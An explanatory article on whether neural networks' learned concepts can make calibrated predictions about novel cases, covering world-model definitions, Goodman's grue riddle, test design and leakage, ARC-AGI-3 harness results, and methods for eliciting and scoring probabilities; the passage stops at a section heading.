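# Can an AI system's learned concepts predict novel outcomes?

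## What is being asked: concepts, novelty and calibrated prediction

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, learn internal distinctions from their training data. These often match concepts people have words for, such as whether a review is favourable, where the pieces are on a game board, or which molecules kill bacteria. The question is whether such a learned concept lets a network predict, with sensible probabilities, what happens in situations unlike its training data. This question arises in machine learning, forecasting and the philosophy of science. It matters in practice because people most want predictions about things nobody has tested yet, such as a new drug.

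### What a network learns

A neural network turns an input into an output by arithmetic. The input, such as a text or an image, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The weights start random. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the right answers (for a language model, the words that actually come next in a text) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over a very large number of examples. The final weights are, strictly speaking, what the network has learned, and no engineer writes concepts such as "force" or "sentiment" into them.

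Activations are the numbers that a network's layers produce for a given input. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training, so researchers study the activations to learn what the network represents about a particular input. A learned concept is a distinction that the network acquired in training and represents in its activations, often as a direction. For example, the activations for a review can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the points for favourable reviews may lie further along some direction than the points for hostile ones. To find such a direction, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations.

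*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a classic case from 2017. Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Although they had not trained it to identify sentiment, the activation of one of its neurons predicted a review's sentiment as well as the best methods of the day. They then intervened, which in this field means changing an internal activation to see how the output changes. The network wrote negative text when they held the neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

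Li and colleagues generalise from cases like this one. They split the network into an early part, f₁, which turns an input into activations, and a late part, which turns activations into an output. The input is itself an observation, α, of some state of the world, w. The activations contain a model of the world if a simple function g can read off them what a simple description φ would state about the world directly:

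φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))), at least approximately.

In the sentiment case, w is the reviewer with their mood, φ is a human labeller's judgement and g picks out the one neuron. The definition requires g to be simple because a complicated enough g could extract almost anything from almost any activations. The model also counts as learned only if no equally simple function can read the same thing off the raw input. Bare statistics of which words occur together already contain rough traces of gender and of which capital belongs to which country, so finding the same traces in a network's activations is weak evidence that the network learned anything beyond those statistics.

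"World model" is a looser term, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that it lacks a precise definition. Engineers who build planning agents use it to mean a component that predicts how an environment changes and how the change depends on the agent's actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) uses the term in this way, and adds that such a model need not copy the world in detail so long as it represents what useful prediction and control require. Li and colleagues require only a representation of the current state, and leave the effects of actions for later work. This difference matters a great deal for prediction, because a network could represent exactly where every piece stands on a board and contain nothing about what a move would do. A world model in the full sense is an internal account of the states a system can be in and what follows from each. It may also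 be local, meaning that it operates only for some states of the world, and Li and colleagues speculate that local models are the best that general-purpose systems can achieve.

### Predictive grip

A learned concept helps a network predict novel outcomes when the network's predictions of those outcomes are informative, calibrated and due to that concept. An outcome is novel here if the network cannot predict it correctly by recalling its training data or by matching the case to a similar example in that data.

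Suppose that 30 of 100 untested compounds will turn out to work. A forecaster who gives every compound a 30% chance is calibrated, because about 30% of them do work, but her forecasts don't help a chemist decide which compound to try first. An informative forecaster improves on the average rate by separating compounds that work from compounds that don't. Now suppose a network assigns a 95% chance to 40 of the compounds, of which 24 work, and a 5% chance to the other 60, of which 6 work. Its forecasts are informative, because the success rate is 60% in the first group and 10% in the second. But they are not calibrated, and a company that took the 95% at face value would expect 2 failures among the 40 compounds and get 16. If the network had assigned 60% and 10% instead, its forecasts would have been both informative and calibrated.

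Even those better forecasts don't show why the network succeeded. It might represent how a compound binds to its target, or it might represent the habits of the laboratory that supplied the compound, if good laboratories tend to supply good candidates. Either kind of network could earn the same score on these 100 compounds. But forecasts that rested on laboratory habits would lose their basis if the compounds came from an unfamiliar laboratory. That change would be a distribution shift (a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is now given). A claim about which concept the network learned extends to the next batch of compounds, which the score doesn't cover, so the claim needs separate evidence.

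### Green, grue and the limits of a good record

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic argument that no record of success, however long, can settle which concept is at work. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a gemologist has examined many emeralds before some date t and found them all green. Goodman defines a thing as "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald the gemologist has examined is therefore grue as well as green, so the observations support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". Yet the grue hypothesis predicts that the first emerald examined after t will be blue, while the green hypothesis predicts that it will be green. Infinitely many other predicates of this sort also fit the observations and lead to other incompatible predictions.

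Hume argued that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions about the future. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) stresses that Goodman's riddle is a different problem. The riddle takes Hume's point as given and concerns why people treat some statements as legitimate conjectures and dismiss others that the data support equally well.

Goodman argued that we cannot reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He added "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and otherwise green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen", so the definition of "green" would mention the date. Appealing to simplicity has the same problem, since which hypothesis is simpler depends on the language it is written in. The computer scientist Scott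 Aaronson discusses this reply in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) and adds that anyone who defines basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should not be surprised to make wrong predictions. That seems right, but it gives no way to identify such concepts beforehand.

A probe might find a direction in a neural network's activations along which every green emerald in the training images scores high. This result is equally consistent with a network that represents green and one that represents a grue-like property, which matches green on every training image but differs elsewhere. More images of the same kind would not distinguish the two. The network's inductive bias, its tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another, determines which concept it learns. Researchers can observe that bias only on cases where the candidate concepts disagree.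 A similar problem arises for a network trained on planetary orbits, because Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces can fit the same recorded paths.

Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible, meaning that their past instances support predictions about new ones. He attributed the difference between "green" and "grue" to entrenchment. People have used "green" in many earlier predictions and "grue" in hardly any, and on his account, when two hypotheses have equally good records, the one with the better entrenched predicates overrides its rival. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, remarks that this solution has received surprisingly little attention. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, objects that, for all we know, a predicate's entrenchment reflects an arbitrary accident of history. Entrenchment describes which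 predicates people project but gives no reason to expect the next emerald to be green. It is also an awkward guide to networks, because although a language model trained on human writing may well pick up our entrenched vocabulary, a network trained on raw measurements has no such history to draw on.

W. V. Quine (1969) argued that a projectible predicate picks out the members of a kind. Green emeralds form a kind because they resemble one another more than a green emerald resembles a blue one, even if both of those are grue. Quine conceded that the scientific standing of "similarity" was dubious, but he trusted our sense of it because natural selection favoured ancestors whose sense of similarity tracked properties that were useful to track.

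Buckner objects that this gives us some reason to trust the predicates that strike us as natural, but no reason to think that others fail to project. His evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. In a famous one, a change that no human can detect makes a network label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers attributed such errors to overfitting, in which a network learns noise specific to its training set. But Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that networks trained only on adversarial images classified new, unaltered photographs well. When they removed the features responsible from the training images, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures. Some features that are meaningless to humans evidently do project, at least to new photographs of the same general sort, though these results don't show whether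 they would project under a larger shift. Buckner also warns that a feature can be useful for prediction and still be an artifact, as a lens flare is. So we can't vet a network's concepts by whether they look natural to us.

### Understanding as answering what-if questions

Goodman's problem is closely related to the difference between a law and a coincidence. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son doesn't support the claim that all the men there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the law also covers cases that never arise (if the thing in my hand were copper, it would conduct), while the coincidence does not. Even if every man in the room is a third son, a stranger would not become one by walking in.

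On a common view in philosophy, to understand something is to see how its parts fit together. James Woodward interprets this "seeing" as the ability to answer the question "what if things had been different?". Someone who understands a system can anticipate which changes in one part would alter another part, and which would not. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), which draws on philosophy, cognitive science and computer science, applies this idea to machines. It concludes that understanding covers the possibilities a system allows as well as its actual behaviour.

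Chen and colleagues compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², which ignores air friction, and gets 76%. On an ability-based account, understanding consists in performance, so someone with only this test to go on would say LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. On a model-based account, understanding consists in what is inside the system, which favors EQUATION because only EQUATION represents how distance depends on time. The two accounts disagree less when the test includes a time missing from the table, because EQUATION then succeeds where LOOK-UP fails. Chen and colleagues do not choose between the programs. They advise stating whether a test result is supposed to constitute understanding or only to be evidence for it, and keeping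 the claim as narrow as the evidence. For example, good predictions in a vacuum do not show an understanding of falling objects in general. The right internal structure is also not enough if the system does not use it correctly. We would hesitate to credit a person with understanding Newton's law of gravitation if their brain encoded it but they regularly misapplied it.

Predictive grip is what Chen and colleagues call a hybrid account, since it requires both performance on novel cases and an internal source of that performance. It also requires calibration, which answering what-if questions does not by itself require. EQUATION answers every what-if question about time with a single number. For a feather dropped in still air, it gives the distance a stone would fall, with no indication that the answer is less reliable for the feather.

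### Predicting the world and predicting the model

Whether we can predict what an AI system will do is a separate question from whether it can predict what will happen, though the two are easily confused. Anyone with a copy of LOOK-UP's table can predict every answer the program will give, but the program cannot predict anything about a time that is not in the table. The opposite case is more common in current science. Buckner mentions networks that predict how proteins fold better than specialists do, by means that people find hard to follow.

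He also reports an experiment by Zhou and Firestone (2019) in which people looked at images designed to fool networks, many of them meaningless patterns, and guessed which label a machine would assign. For most of the images, they guessed correctly at rates well above chance, even though the machine's labels had no bearing on what the images showed.

Research on the inside of networks is directly useful mostly for predicting the model itself. When Radford and colleagues set the sentiment neuron to a fixed value, they learned how to make the network write a hostile review, but not whether the next real customer would be pleased. Chen and colleagues treat a human's understanding of an AI system as a separate case of understanding. The what-if test is the same here. A user who understands the system can tell how its answer would change if the input were different.

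To show that a network succeeds on novel cases because of a particular concept, a researcher has to predict how the network's outputs would change if that concept were altered or absent, and then test that prediction. Without this test, the network's success could be due to any concept that fits the results.

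## Choosing cases the model has not seen

To tell green from grue, researchers need a case where the two concepts lead to different predictions, but the usual way of testing a network rarely includes one. Researchers set aside a random part of their data before training and test the network on it afterwards. That part resembles the rest in nearly every respect, including the years, laboratories and range of temperatures it comes from. To test whether a learned concept predicts novel outcomes, researchers need cases that differ from the training data in a specific way they have chosen.

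### Building the test

A researcher can build such a test in six steps:

1. Write down the concept that the network supposedly uses, and at least one rival concept that fits the training data equally well.
2. Pick a kind of novelty for which the two concepts lead to different predictions.
3. Collect or generate cases of that kind, along with familiar cases of about the same difficulty.
4. Check that the answers could not have reached the network through its training data, a search tool or the wording of the question.
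5. Fix the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts, and record the network's probabilities before anyone looks up the outcomes.
6. Score simple baselines on the same cases.

If the network might be judging compounds by their laboratory, step 2 needs compounds from a laboratory with a poor record, including some that work. A network that relies on the laboratory's reputation will rate them all lower. More compounds from the same laboratories won't help. The familiar cases in step 3 provide a baseline. A score of 60% on new compounds is a sharp drop if the network gets 90% on familiar ones, but no drop if it gets 60% on those too.

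### Six kinds of novelty

A case can be new to a model because it happened after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. A model with a June cutoff cannot have read whether a central bank raised interest rates in September, so it could not have predicted the outcome by recalling it. ForecastBench tests language models on future events in this way, and SciPredict tests them on the results of recent experiments. But most things change little between June and September. Central banks leave rates alone at many meetings, so a program that always predicts "no change" will often be right without representing anything about inflation.

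Other tests use a value outside the range of the training data. For example, a network that has seen balls roll at up to 4 metres per second has to predict the path of a ball rolling at 6 metres per second. Success suggests that the network has learned a relation that holds beyond its data, since a stored table of training examples would not cover the new speed. It doesn't show which relation the network learned, because a ball that keeps its speed and one that slows down very gradually follow nearly the same path over a short stretch of floor.

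A test can also combine familiar parts in a new way, such as a jar and a see-saw that were both common in training but never appeared in the same scene. If the network correctly predicts how they collide, it represents the parts separately enough to recombine them. This result doesn't show whether the network can make predictions about objects it has never seen. It is also weaker evidence if the training data contained nearly every other pairing, because the network may have been trained on a very similar pair.

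Changing a task's rules while keeping its method tests whether a network has learned a general procedure or only a habit. Someone who understands carrying can add in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8, even if they have only added in base 10. Success shows that the network can apply the procedure under a stated rule, but not that it could discover the rule. Base 9 may also not be new to the network, since textbooks discuss it.

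Researchers can pose a new question about a familiar system by keeping the data the same and changing what the model must predict. For example, they have trained networks on planetary orbits and then tested whether the networks could predict the forces on the planets. A network that predicts the forces correctly represents something its original task did not require. However, predicting the new quantity often requires some further training, and that training can introduce the concept the researchers are looking for.

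Finally, a new case can be created by intervening on the system that the model learned about. A barometer's needle falls before rain, so a network trained on weather records will learn to predict rain from the needle. Pushing the needle down by hand does not cause rain, and only a network that separates causes from signs will predict that. This is an intervention on the world, unlike the interventions on a network's activations described earlier. A correct prediction shows that the network has this one causal link right, but neighbouring links need their own tests. A language model may also have read about the barometer, since it is a stock example in textbooks.

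Most cases of practical interest are new in several ways. A trial of an untested drug lies in the future, the drug may combine familiar chemical groups in an unfamiliar way, and giving it to patients is an intervention. If the network fails, the researcher can't tell which kind of novelty caused the failure, so it makes sense to vary one kind at a time first.

### Checking novelty, and how answers leak

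The training cutoff is the easiest check, because the weights cannot contain an answer that did not exist when training ended. Developers state cutoffs with varying precision, and later rounds of training can use newer data than the first, so it is sensible to leave a few months between the stated cutoff and the test cases. For older answers, researchers can search the training data for passages that share long strings of words with the test. This catches copies but misses paraphrases, and outsiders can't do it for most commercial models because they don't have access to the data.

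Researchers can avoid both problems by generating the cases themselves and keeping them private. The ARC Prize Foundation does this for its ARC-AGI puzzles. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule. But the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports signs of a leak. Its staff gave Google's Gemini 3 the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or its colour code. The model's reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC-AGI does.

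The foundation infers that ARC-AGI data are well represented in the model. This matters even if no private puzzle has leaked. A developer can have a model write and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked. The training data then include a puzzle very similar to each test puzzle, but no exact copies. The foundation therefore advises making private tests different in kind from any public examples.

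Leaks are harder to stop in forecasting. Waiting for new events can take months, so researchers often backtest by having a model forecast a past event using only what people knew beforehand. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore later knowledge fails, because models cannot reliably identify which of their facts date from before the event. It proposes splitting the model's explanation into single claims, tracing each to a date, and regenerating the forecast from only the claims that were known before the event.

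A search tool can also reveal the answer, even when it returns only old pages. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020. The results included an article on how the Electoral College works, which is connected to that date only because of the events at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Presumably the search engine ranks old pages by what people search for now. A forecaster who saw these results could guess roughly what had happened.

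The choice of questions can also leak information about the outcomes. Someone who writes questions about last year from a news archive will ask about things that turned out to be newsworthy. They are more likely to ask "Will the minister resign in March?" about a minister who resigned, or nearly did, than about one whose position was never in doubt. Questions about events that have not happened yet avoid all of these leaks, but researchers have to wait for the outcomes.

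### Baselines

A network should at least beat a forecast based only on the average rate. If 90% of the bills in a test fail to become law, a program that always predicts failure gets 90% right, and a model that gets 88% right has done worse. The average rate should come from earlier bills, since a real forecaster would not know the rate in the test itself.

Another baseline finds the training case most similar to each test case and copies its outcome. LOOK-UP, the imaginary table of falling distances, becomes this baseline if it returns the nearest entry whenever a time is missing. A network that does no better than this baseline may have learned nothing more general than the table. Similarity can be measured in different ways, such as by shape, speed or wording, so researchers should try several measures.

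Human experts' accuracy gives an idea of how predictable the outcomes are. If experts with the same information can't do better than guessing the average rate, the information may be insufficient, and a network's failure is little evidence about its concepts. If the experts succeed easily where the network fails, the outcomes could be predicted from that information. Even when a network matches the experts, this is weak evidence about how it made its predictions, since both may rely on the same published rule of thumb.

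### Arithmetic in base 9 and other changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks, each in its usual form and with a changed rule. In arithmetic, the models added two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 as well as base 10. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, where a column carries when it reaches nine, as 7 + 2 and then 1 + 2 + 6 both do. In programming, the models worked with "ThonPy", an invented language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In chess, the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, and the models judged whether an opening was legal.

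A model could fail such a task just by overlooking the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added much easier questions under the same rule, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. GPT-4 usually got these right.

The models beat chance on most of the changed tasks but did consistently worse than on the usual versions. In arithmetic, their accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. They did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so the models had probably seen more of them. A general procedure for carrying would work in all four bases. When Wu and colleagues showed GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples, the gap between base 10 and the other bases shrank but remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16.

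One objection is that the changed tasks may simply be harder. Wu and colleagues concede that some of them are. Base 11 has an extra digit, and finding a note of a melody in a new key may take two steps instead of one. But difficulty does not easily explain why the models did better in base 8 than in base 9. Variants of a task that were easier for GPT-4 under the usual rule also tended to be easier under the changed one, which suggests that the models were using some of the same skill in both cases and not only reciting.

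These results describe models from 2023, and later models do far better on puzzles with unfamiliar rules. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Given the evidence of leakage into ARC-AGI, some of that performance may come from practice on similar puzzles. The scores also come from a different test than the base-9 one.

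### Video models and the laws of motion

Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial language model can be certain what was in its training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by generating all their training data themselves. They simulated simple shapes that move, fall and collide in two dimensions, and trained video-generating networks from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million clips. In the basic tests, a network received the first three frames of a clip, enough to work out how fast a ball was moving, and generated the rest. A program then measured the ball's speed in the generated frames and compared it with the speed in the simulator.

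Within the trained range of speeds and sizes, the predictions were almost perfect. For a ball moving at constant speed, a large network trained on 3 million clips had an average speed error of 0.012, close to the measuring program's error of 0.010 on the simulator's own videos. Outside the trained range, the network's error was 0.427, about 35 times as high. More training data did not reliably reduce the error there. A medium-sized network's error was 0.433 after training on 30,000 clips, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

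Results were more encouraging for new combinations of objects. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, which makes 70 possible combinations. Kang and colleagues held back 10 of these and had people judge whether the generated videos looked physically wrong. For the held-back combinations, 67% of videos looked wrong after the model trained on 6 combinations, 18% after 30, and 10% after 60. With a smaller network trained on all 60, 24% still looked wrong. The number of training clips grew with the number of combinations, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of more variety from that of more data.

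A network trained on balls with speeds between 2.5 and 4.0 tended to speed up a slower ball towards that range. When the training data also included mirror-image clips, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction partway through. Another network, trained only on red balls and blue squares, was given the first frames of a blue ball and turned it into a blue square. In all 1,400 tests of colour against shape, the object kept its colour and changed shape. Kang and colleagues conclude that the networks were imitating the closest training example, matching by colour first, then size, then speed and lastly shape. A nearest-example baseline that compared only shapes would not have revealed this.

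The error stayed low when two balls collided at speeds absent from the training data but surrounded on all sides by speeds the data included. A test that fills gaps inside the trained range is therefore much easier than one that goes beyond it, and calling both "out of distribution" hides this difference.

The networks in this study were small, with at most 456 million weights, but later work finds related weaknesses in larger video models. *Apple-π* (2026) reports that current models handle a single law of motion better than a sequence in which the outcome of one law sets the starting conditions for the next. It also reports that they do worse on real scenes than on simulated ones. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that the internal states of video models indicate whether a video is physically plausible, even when the videos those models generate break the same physical laws.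 A wrong prediction therefore does not show that a network lacks the concept, because the network may represent it but fail to use it.

### Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how systems handle unfamiliar environments. It consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, of which 110 are private. The player gets no instructions or stated goal and has to experiment to learn what each action does and what counts as winning. The designers avoided games that resemble existing video games. They also compared the games with one another, treating two as probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. A game qualified only if at least two of ten members of the public completed it the first time they saw it.

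The score for a level depends on how many actions the system takes, *a*, compared with a human baseline, *h*:

level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a cap slightly above human efficiency.

A system that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight. A system that scores 50% could therefore have finished all the games inefficiently, rather than finishing only half of them.

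The foundation tests commercial models on a set of 55 semi-private games. At release, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on them, 0.50%. If every game had five levels, that would equal clearing the easy first level at human efficiency in about four games. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two best scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

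The difference lies in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes that it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

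| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's weights were the same throughout, so the gap cannot come from what it learned in training. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Most likely, Astra could work out the rules of nearly every game but lost track of its conclusions when it had to rely on its own notes. Anyone who saw only the 62.7% might have wrongly concluded that it lacked the concepts for the remaining games.

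OpenAI had run into the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 38.3% when its reasoning was kept and long histories were condensed, compared with 7.8% in the official harness. That is nearly a fivefold rise, but OpenAI reports a threefold rise in its title, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

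A harness can also raise a score by supplying knowledge the model lacks. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built after studying some of the public games. In another game, it scored 0.0% either way. Under Chollet's rule, a harness must not be built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but general settings available to every customer are allowed. By that rule, 99.9% is a legitimate result for Astra with OpenAI's memory features, and 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models' scores in the Standard harness, though both results depend on more than the network itself.

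A model's score may also reflect training on similar games. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder reports that its gains were narrower on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on games of this genre, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. Astra also came out months after the format became public, so it too may have been trained on similar games.

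ARC-AGI-3 does not measure calibration. A player submits moves, not probabilities, and the score depends only on how many moves it needed. A model that is certain of a wrong rule can therefore lose as much for a wasted move as one that merely suspects the rule is true. In a separate run with programming tools, Astra wrote code that compared its predictions with what happened next, but those predictions did not count towards any score. Researchers could measure calibration by asking the model, before each move, for the probability of each possible result. Because the games are deterministic, those probabilities would mostly reflect how sure the model was of the rules it had worked out.

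## Eliciting probabilities and scoring them

A language model produces text, so a researcher who wants a probability from it has to choose a method for getting one, and different methods can give very different numbers for the same prediction. The researcher also has to choose how to score those numbers, and one of the most popular scores can rank a forecaster who knows nothing about the individual cases above one who can tell them apart.

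### Getting a probability from a language model

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Suppose the question is "Will this compound kill the bacteria? Answer Yes or No." If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.54 and "No" 0.36, with the rest spread over other tokens, a researcher can rescale the two to add up to one, giving a forecast of 0.6 for "Yes". *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) does the same with the answer letters of multiple-choice questions.

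This works when the whole answer is a single token. For a longer answer, the token probabilities measure how likely the model is to use that exact wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, but the model divides its probability between them. Long answers also get low probabilities because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities to correct for length, but the result is not the probability of any event.

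Semantic confidence is the share of a model's sampled answers that mean the same as its most common answer, so differences in wording don't affect it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and used a second language model to group wordy answers by meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", the semantic confidence is 70%. For a yes-or-no forecast, the share of "yes" answers can serve as the probability of the event.

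Semantic confidence measures how consistently a model gives an answer, and a model that has picked up a popular mistake may repeat it 50 times out of 50. In base models, semantic confidence still often matches accuracy, as a by-product of training. Measuring it also takes a lot of compute, and 50 samples give only a rough estimate. If the model would answer "yes" 70% of the time in the long run, the share in 50 samples could easily be from 57% to 83%.

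The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. This works even for commercial models that hide their token probabilities, but the answers cluster around certain values. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that stated confidence mostly falls between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to get a finer number. The model begins to write its confidence as "0.", and the researcher averages over the ten digits that could come next, weighting each by its token probability and counting the digit *d* as *d*/10 + 0.05. If the model gives "7" a probability of 0.6 and "9" a probability of 0.4, the result is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.83, whereas the written answer would probably have begun with 0.7.

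Stated confidence may also be a weak indicator of whether an answer is correct. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five small open models (7 to 9 billion weights) ready-made answers and asked them only for the probability that each was correct. On average, the models rated correct answers just 5.6 percentage points higher than plausible wrong ones, and in 22% of pairs they rated the correct answer lower. On trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the dataset's reference form raised stated confidence by 11.4 points.

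Finally, researchers can train a confidence head, which is a probe that outputs a probability. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, trained one on the activations at the last token of a response to predict whether a second, independent response would reach the same answer. Their head therefore estimates the model's consistency from one response instead of many. A head trained on whether answers were correct would estimate correctness instead. Either head has to extrapolate from its training cases to novel ones, so it may give a bad probability for a novel case even if the model represents that case well.

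Which method is best calibrated depends on details that many studies do not report. Kim and Kang kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they measured the token probabilities. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset they tested, this change alone reversed whether token scores or stated confidence had the lower calibration error. A claim that a model was "73% confident" therefore means little without the exact prompt. A researcher who tries several prompts and reports only the one that scores best has also used the outcomes to choose the forecasts.

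### Five scores

Suppose there are N cases. The forecast for case *i* is *pᵢ*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between them:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)².

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Some forecasting results use the Brier Index, a transformed version of this score.

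The log score is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

Log = −(1/N) Σ [*yᵢ* ln *pᵢ* + (1 − *yᵢ*) ln(1 − *pᵢ*)].

Lower log scores are also better. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats extreme mistakes. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 for that case, but her overall log score is infinite however good her other forecasts are.

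Expected calibration error (ECE) compares forecasts with frequencies. The researcher sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and computes

ECE = Σ (*nₖ*/N) × |average forecast in bin *k* − frequency of the event in bin *k*|,

where *nₖ* is the number of cases in bin *k*. Studies of question answering usually put the model's confidence in its answer in place of the forecast, and its accuracy in place of the event's frequency.

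Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) introduced in *Smooth ECE*, does away with bins. At each point *t* between 0 and 1, it averages the errors *yᵢ* − *pᵢ* with weights that are large for forecasts near *t* and fade along a bell curve for those further away. It then adds up the sizes of these averages:

smECE = ∫ |(1/N) Σ K(*t*, *pᵢ*)(*yᵢ* − *pᵢ*)| d*t*,

where K is the bell curve. A fixed procedure chooses the width of the curve, so the researcher has no setting to adjust.

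AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well the forecasts rank the cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the event occurred got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it did not, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not measure calibration, since halving every forecast would leave it unchanged.

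### Why a proper score rewards honest probabilities

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *p*. She expects to pay (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and *p*² with probability 1 − *q*. Her expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last step adds and subtracts *q*². She can't change *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is smallest when *p* = *q*, so she does best by reporting exactly what she believes. The log score has the same property. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a score proper if an honest forecast gets the best expected result, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well.

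Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. For example, if the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.4 would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.4, but only 0.40 for reporting 0. She would do best to round every forecast to 0 or 1, which would hide how sure she was.

A language model with fixed weights does not adjust its forecasts in response to its score, but properness still matters for comparing models. With enough cases, a proper score will not rank a model that gives exaggerated probabilities above one that gives the true probabilities, whereas an improper score might.

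### Splitting the Brier score

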